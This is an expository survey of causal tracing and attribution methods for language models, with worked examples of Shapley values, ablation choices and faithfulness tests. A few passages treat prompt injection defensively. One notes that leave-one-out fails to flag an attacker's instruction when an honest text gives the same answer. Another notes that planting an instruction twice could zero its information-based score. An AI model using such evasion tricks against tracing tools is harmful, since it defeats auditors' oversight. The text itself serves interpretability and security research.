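# Automated causal tracing from input tokens to output tokens in language models

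## How a language model turns input into output, and what tracing asks

Causal tracing is a family of methods for finding which parts of a language model's input led to a given part of its output, and by what steps inside the network. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights, and any rules it follows are implicit in them. Tracing methods therefore work by experiment. They change something in the input or inside the network, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. Some methods save computation by estimating that change without the second run. In automated tracing, algorithms and, more recently, other language models do this work.

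Developers use such traces to debug wrong answers and to spot biases, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. People who rely on a model for decisions want to know what information an answer rests on, for instance whether a figure in a summary came from the contract in the prompt. This need motivates *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Security auditors look for hidden causes, such as an instruction that an attacker has buried in a web page the model reads, or a behaviour that training may have left in the model and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their tracing tools can sometimes flag worrying internal steps that are not clear from the model's responses.

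### One prompt, one token

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". Like most current language models, Haiku is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The sizes below are for a different transformer, gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives them in full.

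A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of 2,880 numbers learned during training. The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, so it becomes about ten vectors, one per position.

Each vector then goes through a stack of 36 layers. A layer does not replace the vector; it computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless some layer actively cancels it. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then (leaving out some rescaling)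 each layer makes two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \sum_h \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}\big(x_1^{\,l-1},\dots,x_i^{\,l-1}\big), \qquad x_i^{\,l} = \tilde{x}_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l}\big)$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads, the only parts of the network that move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. In the standard design, the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed by training. The weights determine where the information comes from, and the matrix determines what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. At the final word "is", a head with a large weight on "Dallas" would carry information about Dallas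 to the position where the model computes its answer. Without attention, the model could use only the word "is" at that position. A transformer with no layers can learn only which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 attention heads. In alternate layers, these heads can attend only to the last 128 tokens, so information from an earlier instruction has to travel through the remaining layers or in several steps through intermediate tokens.

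The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$. The outputs of $g$ are the neuron activations. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation. Instead of a single MLP, gpt-oss-120b uses a set of 128 smaller networks, and a routing step picks four of them for each token.

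After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, which yields a number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The final position is the right place to read them because heads look only backwards, which makes it (as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out) the only position with access to the whole input. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

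$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

If a vocabulary had just three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 1 for "Dallas", their probabilities would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The log-probability of "Austin" would be the natural logarithm of 0.867, about −0.14. Probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. This means a component can raise the logit of "Austin" and still make "Austin" less likely. If it adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and 3 to that of "Houston", each token has a probability of just under one half. A method's findings therefore depend on which of these quantities it explains.

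Since every component adds to the stream, and the last step is a matrix multiplication, the logit for "Austin" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding of the last token. Each term is only a component's direct contribution, but a head in layer 5 also changes what layers 6 to 36 compute. Ferrando and colleagues write out the routes for a toy model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. There are four, since information can pass through or skip each head. A model with 36 layers of 64 heads, still without MLPs, has 65 to the power 36 routes, or roughly $10^{65}$, which is far too many to inspect by hand.

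### From one token to a whole response

To produce more than one token, the model draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. A response of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. To explain the response as a whole, a method needs a single number for it, the target score. Liang and colleagues use the summed log-probability of a fixed response $y$ given the prompt $x$:

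$$F(x;y) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the response tokens before token $t$. If the tokens in a two-token response have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the response's score is ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.92, the logarithm of the pair's probability, 0.4.

The loop complicates all tracing of long outputs, because a token in the prompt can affect a late output token either directly, through attention, or indirectly, through tokens the model generated in between (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026). Suppose a user pastes in three invoices and asks for the total, and the model lists the amount on each invoice before adding them up. When it produces the total, it may draw almost entirely on its own list rather than directly on the invoices.

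Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that most existing methods count only direct influence. They instead measure how strongly each generated token depends on everything before it, multiply these shares along each chain, and add the results. Suppose 5% of the influence on a total comes directly from an invoice and 90% comes from the model's list, and 80% of the influence on the list comes from that invoice. The invoice's share of the influence on the total is then 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77, compared with 0.05 if only direct influence is counted.

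On their measures, this improved existing methods by an average of up to 40%. They tested it on tasks that need several steps of retrieval or reasoning, where the gain should be largest. The two counts are the same when the output is a single token. The multiplication also assumes that influence combines linearly and is never negative, which Walker and Ewetz present as a working abstraction rather than a description of what the network does. Still, the omission they point to is serious for models that reason at length before answering. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, so nearly everything between the question and the answer is the model's own text.

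Some models work differently. Liang and colleagues also trace a hybrid model in which a recurrent memory performs some of the functions of attention. Diffusion language models, the subject of *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), fill in a whole region of text over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right.

### Three questions, and what automation means for each

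"Why did the model say Austin?" runs together three questions that need different methods.

One question is which parts of the input mattered. For the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" and "capital" presumably rank near the top and "Fact" near the bottom. Researchers call this input attribution, and automating it means having an algorithm score every token. This is harder than finding where the answer appears in the text. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them is wanted. That phrase should therefore get a score too, along with the names. A token can also count against the response, so scores can be positive or negative.

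Token scores don't show how the model reached its output. "Dallas" would score equally high whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the network and found evidence of both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut alongside it. Researchers call the part of the network that carries out such a behaviour a circuit. In automated tracing, an algorithm finds the circuit. An early example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It removes connections from the network one after another to isolate those that the behaviour needs. Ferrando and colleagues point out that every removal requires a run of the model, which becomes impractical for large models, and that a person must still design the test prompts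 and the altered versions to compare them with.

A tracing algorithm returns numbered units with weights between them, and someone still has to work out what the units mean, for example that a certain group stands for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues did this by hand, looking at texts that activate each unit and grouping the units that seemed to play the same role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier circuit tracing depended on ad hoc human reading of this kind. In their system, an algorithm forms the groups, one language model describes each group in words, and each description is scored by how well a second model can predict the group's behaviour from it. They call the system fully automated, although a person still chooses the number of groups.

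The last of these steps is also the easiest to get wrong without noticing, because a fluent description can be false. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions, and treats a description as a hypothesis until it is validated. The paper also separates the question of why a model made one particular decision from that of how it solves a whole class of problems. A trace of the Dallas prompt helps answer the first question, but it doesn't establish that the model handles every city and state in the same way.

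### Two senses of the term, and a different kind of tracing

"Causal tracing" has a broad and a narrow sense, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) uses both within a few paragraphs. The term first appears in a heading for methods that intervene on a model to establish causes, rather than only detect whether some information is present in the activations. It then names a specific procedure from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which damages the model's input and restores internal states one at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. Ferrando and colleagues use the term in an intermediate sense, as another name for activation patching, the general technique of overwriting an activation in one run with a value from elsewhere. Here, "causal tracing" alone has the broad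 sense, and "the 2022 procedure" refers to the narrow one.

Tracing an output to the prompt is also different from tracing it to the training data. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to input features, to internal components and to training examples, and argue that all three rely on much the same mathematics. The experiments differ, however. Researchers can test a token in the prompt by removing it and running the same model again. The most direct way to test a training example is to remove it from the training set, train a new model and compare the two models. For a large model, this takes so much compute that researchers nearly always approximate it. The two kinds of tracing also give different answers. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas isn't in the Dallas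 prompt. The model learned it from documents in its training data, which tracing to the prompt cannot identify.

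## What it means for an input to influence an output

A claim that a sentence in a prompt influenced a response compares two runs of the model, one with the sentence and one without it. The comparison also requires choosing which other parts of the prompt to keep, what text (if any) replaces the sentence, and whether to keep the response fixed or have the model write a new one. These choices can reverse which of two passages ranks as more influential, so an attribution score means little unless they are specified.

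### Four ways to score one part of a prompt

Split the context into $n$ parts, which can be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and call the full set $N$. For any subset $S$, let $x_S$ be the prompt with only the parts in $S$ left in; the user's question always stays. With the response $y$ held fixed, the target score becomes a function of $S$:

$$v(S) = F(x_S; y)$$

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply this function to the documents that a search step places in a model's prompt. The response $y$ is the one the model gave to the full prompt, and it stays the same for every subset. For each subset, the program feeds the tokens of $y$ to the model and records the probability the model gives to each, a procedure known as teacher forcing.

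Leave-one-out removes part $i$ from an otherwise complete prompt. The single-part measure does the opposite and puts part $i$ into an otherwise empty one:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad \text{single}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Each needs about $n+1$ runs of the model. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the subtraction in the single-part measure, but this doesn't change the ranking.

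The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, covers everything between these extremes. Put the parts into the prompt one at a time in a random order, and note how much the score changes when part $i$ arrives. The average of that change over all possible orders is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

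These scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the total difference that the context makes. Suppose a document states that Paris is the capital of France, and the model already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 without any documents. The documents' scores for that one-token answer can add up to at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, so the document has barely influenced the answer even though it supports it.

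Shapley scores also add across value functions. Since the target score is a sum over tokens, a document's score for a whole response equals the sum of its scores for the individual tokens, and an analyst can break it down sentence by sentence. The axioms behind the Shapley value constrain the rule for dividing a total, and the Shapley value satisfies them whatever $v$ is. Nematov and colleagues write that these axioms generally fail for language models because the log-likelihood is not additive over documents, but they seem to confuse a property of the division rule with a property of $v$. Non-additivity does limit prediction, because if two documents interact, the sum of their scores need not equal the effect of removing both.

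The fourth measure approximates the model with a much simpler one. It takes random subsets, computes $v$ for each, and looks for weights that bring

$$v(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

as close to equality as possible. The weight $w_i$ is the score of part $i$. An early version for language models is ContextCite, from 2024. As *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure, each source stays in the context with a probability $q$, independently of the others, and the program records the log-odds of the response, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for each thinned-out context. It then fits the weights by Lasso regression, which adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$ and so sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits contexts in which only a few sentences matter, and it allows the number of runs to be smaller than the number of sentences.

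ContextCite's developers tested it on responses by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. With 32 random ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding the sources whose removal hurt the response most and at predicting the effect of random removals. Using more ablations, up to 256, could improve it further. Wang and colleagues found it less accurate than their own method on longer contexts.

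### Conjunction, redundancy and suppression

The four measures agree when every part contributes independently. Wang and colleagues describe two situations where the measures disagree. In the first, the user asks who is taller, Alice or Charlie, and the context contains "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", so the model needs both sentences. In the second, the user asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out, and two texts each give the same date, so either text is enough.

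A third situation is suppression. Suppose one passage gives the date, another says that the date is confidential and tells the model to decline, and the model declines. To explain why the date is missing, the analyst has to set $y$ to the date, even though the model did not give that response, and measure which parts of the input lower its score.

All three reduce to games with two players. Let $v$ be 1 if the model would give the answer in question and 0 if it would not:

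| | Conjunction | Redundancy | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with neither, first, second, both | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Single part | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) |
| Linear surrogate, $q$ = ½, no penalty | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Leave-one-out finds no influence from either text when each is enough to produce the answer, and the single-part measure finds none from either when both are needed. In Wang and colleagues' version of the *Andor* example, one of the two texts is an attacker's instruction to output the date. Removing it doesn't change the answer, because the honest text yields the same one, so leave-one-out doesn't identify the instruction as an influence.

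The Shapley value gives every relevant sentence a nonzero score here, but it gives the conjunction and the redundant pair identical scores. Someone who wants to stop the model from giving an answer would need to tell the two cases apart, because deleting either sentence is enough in a conjunction, while both redundant sentences must be deleted.

The linear surrogate's weights depend on how much of the context survives each ablation. In these games, they are $q$ for each sentence of the conjunction and $1-q$ for each redundant sentence. The weights approach the leave-one-out scores as $q$ approaches 1 and the single-part scores as it approaches 0. Averaging the weights over all values of $q$ gives the Shapley value. *AttriBoT* treats ContextCite's weights as approximate leave-one-out scores, which is right if the parts contribute independently or if each ablation removes very little. With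 half of the context missing, the two measures can differ as much as they do in the table. Even the best linear fit is then off by ¼ on each of the four subsets, in both the conjunction and the redundant case.

What separates these two cases is the interaction term, which compares the joint effect of two parts with the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

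With more than two parts, the term becomes an average over subsets of the other parts. A positive value means that the two parts do more together than separately. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the formula to models that control robots, interprets a negative value as either redundancy or suppression, and both games in the table give −1. The individual scores distinguish the two here, since the suppressing passage has a negative score. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) introduces a separate redundancy score, which is high only if at least one part is nearly sufficient alone and the two together do about as well as the better one.

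Whether two passages interact also depends on the units. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.009 with neither passage, 0.09 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. In log-probabilities there is no interaction, because each passage adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 whether or not the other is present. In probabilities, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.729. Wang and colleagues use probabilities, Nematov and colleagues use log-probabilities, and ContextCite uses log-odds, so their results on interacting passages aren't directly comparable.

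Repetition is a harder problem than it appears in the two-player game. If ten retrieved pages contain the same decisive sentence, the Shapley value gives each page a tenth of the credit. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, object to giving credit to repeats because readers may conclude that many independent sources supported the answer. In their example, a walker gets the same directions from A and B and different directions from C. They want A to get the credit and B almost none.

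The RISE score is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much a part of the input reduces uncertainty about the output when all the other parts are already known. By a corollary in the paper, two exact duplicates both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out. In principle, an attacker could therefore keep an instruction's score at zero by planting it twice.

### What goes in the gap

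Deleting "Dallas" from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" leaves "Fact: the capital of the state containing is". If the score of "Austin" falls, part of the fall may come from the broken sentence rather than the missing city. Deletion works better for whole documents because the remaining text still reads normally. ContextCite and TracLLM both use deletion.

Replacing part of an input with a mask marks where text was removed and keeps the length roughly constant. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, replace words or sentences with a mask token. One of their models, DistilBERT, belongs to a family trained to fill in such blanks. Another, a Llama model, is not trained that way, so the mask is unusual text that may itself affect the output.

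Replacing "Dallas" with neutral wording such as "a certain city" keeps the sentence grammatical. The change in score then reflects the effect of knowing which city it is, rather than of having a city in the sentence at all. A counterfactual replacement, such as "Oakland", compares Dallas with Oakland. Whatever the words "capital" and "state" contribute by themselves is present in both runs and cancels out. But "Oakland" also adds information that favours "Sacramento", so some of the fall in the score of "Austin" comes from adding Oakland rather than from removing Dallas.

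Replacing a word with a synonym tests whether the model depends on the word itself or on its meaning. If replacing "trolley" with "tram" doesn't change the output, the model may still be relying heavily on the fact that a vehicle is coming.

Another method leaves the text in place but blocks the model's access to it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) prevents every attention head in every layer from attending to a chosen sentence, and measures how the model's predictions for later sentences change. The paper notes that this assumes the block does not push the model into behaviour it would never show in normal use. Deletion and masking rely on a similar assumption. There is no neutral way to remove text, so a report of influence should state the replacement along with the score.

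### The same response or a new one

Scoring a fixed response takes little computation and gives repeatable results, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model would give a different answer. If removing a style instruction makes the model write "It's Austin" instead of "Austin", the score of the original wording can drop sharply even though the answer is the same.

Keeping the response fixed can also hide an input's influence. In the earlier invoice example, the model lists three amounts before adding them up. If the analyst removes the invoices but keeps the response, the model can still read the amounts from its own list, so the total remains likely. The score of the whole response reflects the removal because the amounts become less likely where they first appear, but a score for the total alone would mostly not reflect it.

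The alternative is to let the model generate the subsequent text again. Bogdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each, averaging 144 sentences per solution. In the first test, they interrupted the model before and after each sentence, forced it to state a final answer 100 times, and compared the two distributions of answers. In the second, they had the model continue freely, 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. To make sure the sentence was gone in the second set, they counted only continuations in which the model replaced it with one of a different meaning.

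Both tests measure the distance between answer distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$. In the second test, $P$ is the distribution without the sentence and $Q$ is the distribution with it. If there is only one wrong answer, and the model gives the right answer 50% of the time without the sentence and 90% with it, the divergence is 0.51.

The forced-answer test gave higher scores to calculations, while the free-continuation test gave higher scores to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a calculation may already follow from the plan, so a model without that sentence soon does the same calculation anyway. Both findings can be true, because forced answers show what the model has worked out so far and free continuation shows which sentences change the reasoning that follows.

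Bogdan and colleagues also compared free continuation with the attention block. Free continuation measures a sentence's total effect on a later one, including effects through the sentences in between, while the block is meant to isolate the direct effect. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They regard this correlation as substantial given the noise and the difference in what the methods measure, but it is still far too low for one measure to replace the other.

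Even free continuation can understate a sentence's importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that reasoning models often bring back an idea a few sentences after an experimenter removes it. The paper calls this resilience and measures it by the number of interventions needed to keep the idea out. Its revised importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns, so it measures the effect of the content rather than the effect of writing it at one point, which is what the simpler score measures.

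Two continuations of the same text can also differ simply because the sampler made different random choices. One solution is to average over 100 runs. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead keeps the randomness fixed. A program can sample a token by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the highest total. If it stores these numbers and reuses them after an edit, any change in the output comes from the edit. This can show what the model would have gone on to write in one particular response had it named purple rather than blue as its favourite colour, but not how often the edit would matter.

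### The cost, and the search for interactions

An exact Shapley value requires $v$ for every subset, or $2^n$ evaluations. Nematov and colleagues computed exact values for ten documents per question, which takes 1,024 evaluations. Twenty parts take about a million, and a hundred take more than $10^{30}$. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders or subsets. Another shortcut, used in *AttriBoT*, is to run smaller stand-in models, which saves time but gives less faithful scores. TracLLM eliminates low-scoring groups of texts step by step, and gradient methods estimate the effect of a removal without carrying it out.

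*MaxShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values with little computation by changing the value function. A second language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set for each point, summed over the points. If two sources score 0.9 and 0.6 on a point, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.3. The method was built to share credit among sources in AI search, and it handles overlapping sources well. But it measures how well the second model rates each source's support for the answer, not how much the source changed the first model's output. It also can't represent a single point that depends on two sources together. Because it uses only the highest individual rating, the two sentences about Alice and Charlie would get no extra credit for supporting a point in combination.

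Measuring interactions takes even more computation, because a hundred sentences form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Kang and colleagues report that earlier methods, which went through all the combinations, worked for only about 20 parts. Their SPEX algorithm handles around 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that each of these contains few parts.

SPEX rewrites the value function as a sum with one coefficient for each set $T$ of parts:

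$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c(T)$$

In a two-player game, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction term. SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into groups, and since few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. It then repeats the measurements with certain parts switched between present and absent. A coefficient changes sign only if its set contains an odd number of the switched parts, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set's members. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels.

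In tests on film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, SPEX predicted the model's output on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part of the input separately. In one case, the answer to a question depended on three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked those three as the most important combination of three.

With 100 parts, however, SPEX needs around 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this about tenfold by using a further regularity. In the models tested, when one member was dropped from an important combination, the remaining set was also important more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one condition at a time, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions off the trees. A conjunction fits this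 pattern because each of its members has some effect on average. A combination whose members have an average effect only jointly does not, and the trees did worse on such interactions in the paper's simulations.

Both algorithms learn mostly from prompts with about half of their parts missing, and both papers evaluate them on such prompts. Only one mask in eight keeps all three sentences of a given group. Good predictions on these prompts do not guarantee a good account of how the model behaves when little or nothing is missing, which is usually what a user wants explained.

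The trees may also differ from the language model they approximate. To correct for this, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, compute the trees' interactions exactly, estimate those of the remaining error from the same runs, and add the two. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower error than ProxySPEX. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, because noise in the estimate can outweigh the gain for larger ones. Their exhaustive checks stop at 25 parts, and for larger inputs they have exact answers only where the explained model has a convenient structure, such as a set of decision trees. Any estimate of how accurate these methods are on a long prompt to a language model is therefore partly an extrapolation.

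Another check is whether the combinations match those that people pick out. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this with eight Gemma 3 models. In one example, the prompt is a question about whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest, so "vegan" and "honey butter" belong together. Agreement is reassuring, but a model may reach the right answer using combinations that no annotator would mark.

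A more direct test is to change the combination and observe the output. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley-based scores for single words attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words, namely both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later reported that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This fits the idea that the familiar wording led the model to answer the original puzzle instead. The evidence comes from a single prompt, though, and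 would be stronger with a control that replaced four other words, or only "pulling" and "lever", with synonyms.

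## Testing whether token scores are faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed. Replacing the words that SPEX picked out, as in the trolley example, is a small test of this. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that language researchers often conflate the two. Someone looking at highlighted words can judge whether they would justify the answer, but not whether they caused it, so *RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, proposed tests that need no human judge.

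*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) shows that attention flow can produce token scores that are convincing but false. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and scores a token by how much could flow from it to the answer. People routinely use such scores to picture which tokens a model uses. In 383 of 384 prompts to Qwen3 models, the method ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of their content. If the sentence containing the answer comes first, the scores highlight it and look right, but they would highlight any other sentence in that position just as strongly.

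A faithful explanation can also look wrong. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence in the prompt and writes something false, a faithful trace should lead to that sentence, even though nothing in the prompt supports the statement.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness as two testable conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for inputs changed by those interventions. The common tests measure agreement, but many objections to them concern validity.

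### Deletion curves

The most widely used test removes text in the order of its scores and watches how fast the target score falls. It comes from the *RISE* paper, and researchers now use "RISE" for the number that summarises the curve. (The information-based RISE score in the previous section is unrelated.)

Liang and colleagues rank the prompt's tokens by score and mask them in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring ones. They mask a token by replacing it with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. After each step they recompute the target score of the original response. Including the result for the full prompt, this gives 21 results, which they rescale so that the full prompt gets 1 and the fully masked prompt gets 0. RISE is the area under the curve of these rescaled results. A good ranking puts the tokens that matter most first, so masking them lowers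 the curve early and gives a lower RISE.

Suppose a lease has five sentences, and the model answers that the deposit is €1,500, due on 1 May. Sentence B gives the amount and D the date. A and E matter slightly, and C not at all. With invented log-probabilities for the response, a good ranking (B, D, A, E, C) and a bad one (C, E, A, D, B) give these curves:

| Sentences masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
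|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, log-probability | −2 | −8 | −11 | −11.5 | −12 | −12 |
| Good ranking, rescaled | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad ranking, log-probability | −2 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | −6 | −12 |
| Bad ranking, rescaled | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

With $s_k$ for the rescaled score after $k$ sentences, the area by the trapezoidal rule is

$$\text{RISE} = \tfrac{1}{5}\Big(\tfrac{s_0+s_5}{2} + s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4\Big)$$

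This gives 0.21 for the good ranking and 0.79 for the bad one.

RISE uses only the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues objected to this in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024) and proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), where lower is again better. At each step, MAS calculates the share of the total attribution that belongs to the text still unmasked, and adds the gap between that share and $s_k$ to the curve. If a method gives the sentences B, D, A, E and C scores of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the shares match the curve exactly and MAS is also 0.21. If it gives them 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the order is the same but the scores understate how much B matters, and MAS rises to 0.40. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) print the formula with the share that belongs to the masked text instead. That looks like a slip, since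 it would give a perfect match a worse score.

The areas only allow comparisons between methods on the same prompts, because the best possible value varies by prompt. If one of five sentences is decisive, the best possible RISE is 0.1. If two of the five each suffice, the curve can't fall until both are masked, so the best possible RISE is 0.3. Liang and colleagues also prevent the curve from rising, so the test ignores any increase from masking text that counted against the response. The insertion test instead adds text back in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

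### Other tests of the same scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a chosen set of text instead of a whole ranking. Let $r$ be the sentences that a method scores highest and $x \setminus r$ the prompt without them. With the target score $F$, the usual definitions are

$$\text{comp} = F(x) - F(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{suff} = F(x) - F(r)$$

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) defines comprehensiveness and sufficiency for classifiers, using the probability of the correct label in place of $F$. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the response should become unlikely without its main sources. Sufficiency should be low, because those sources alone should nearly reproduce the original score. In the lease example, the good ranking's top two sentences have a comprehensiveness of 9 and a sufficiency of 1, while the bad ranking's top two have 0.5 and 9.5.

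Some papers reverse the signs of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write new text from either the chosen sentences (sufficiency) or everything else (comprehensiveness), and uses a second model to judge whether the new text still implies the original statement. Both scores measure how much of the statement survives, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.

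Evidence recall needs prompts in which the experimenter knows where the answer is. Pan and colleagues use tasks from RULER, a benchmark that hides sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" among essays, and count how many tokens of the hidden sentences appear in the top-scoring 10%. Other tasks scatter a chain of variable assignments through the text, and the method has to find every assignment. The 10% cutoff can limit recall. If a 1,024-token prompt contains eight hidden sentences of 20 tokens each, the top 10% can hold at most 102 of those 160 tokens, so even a perfect ranking has a recall of 64%.

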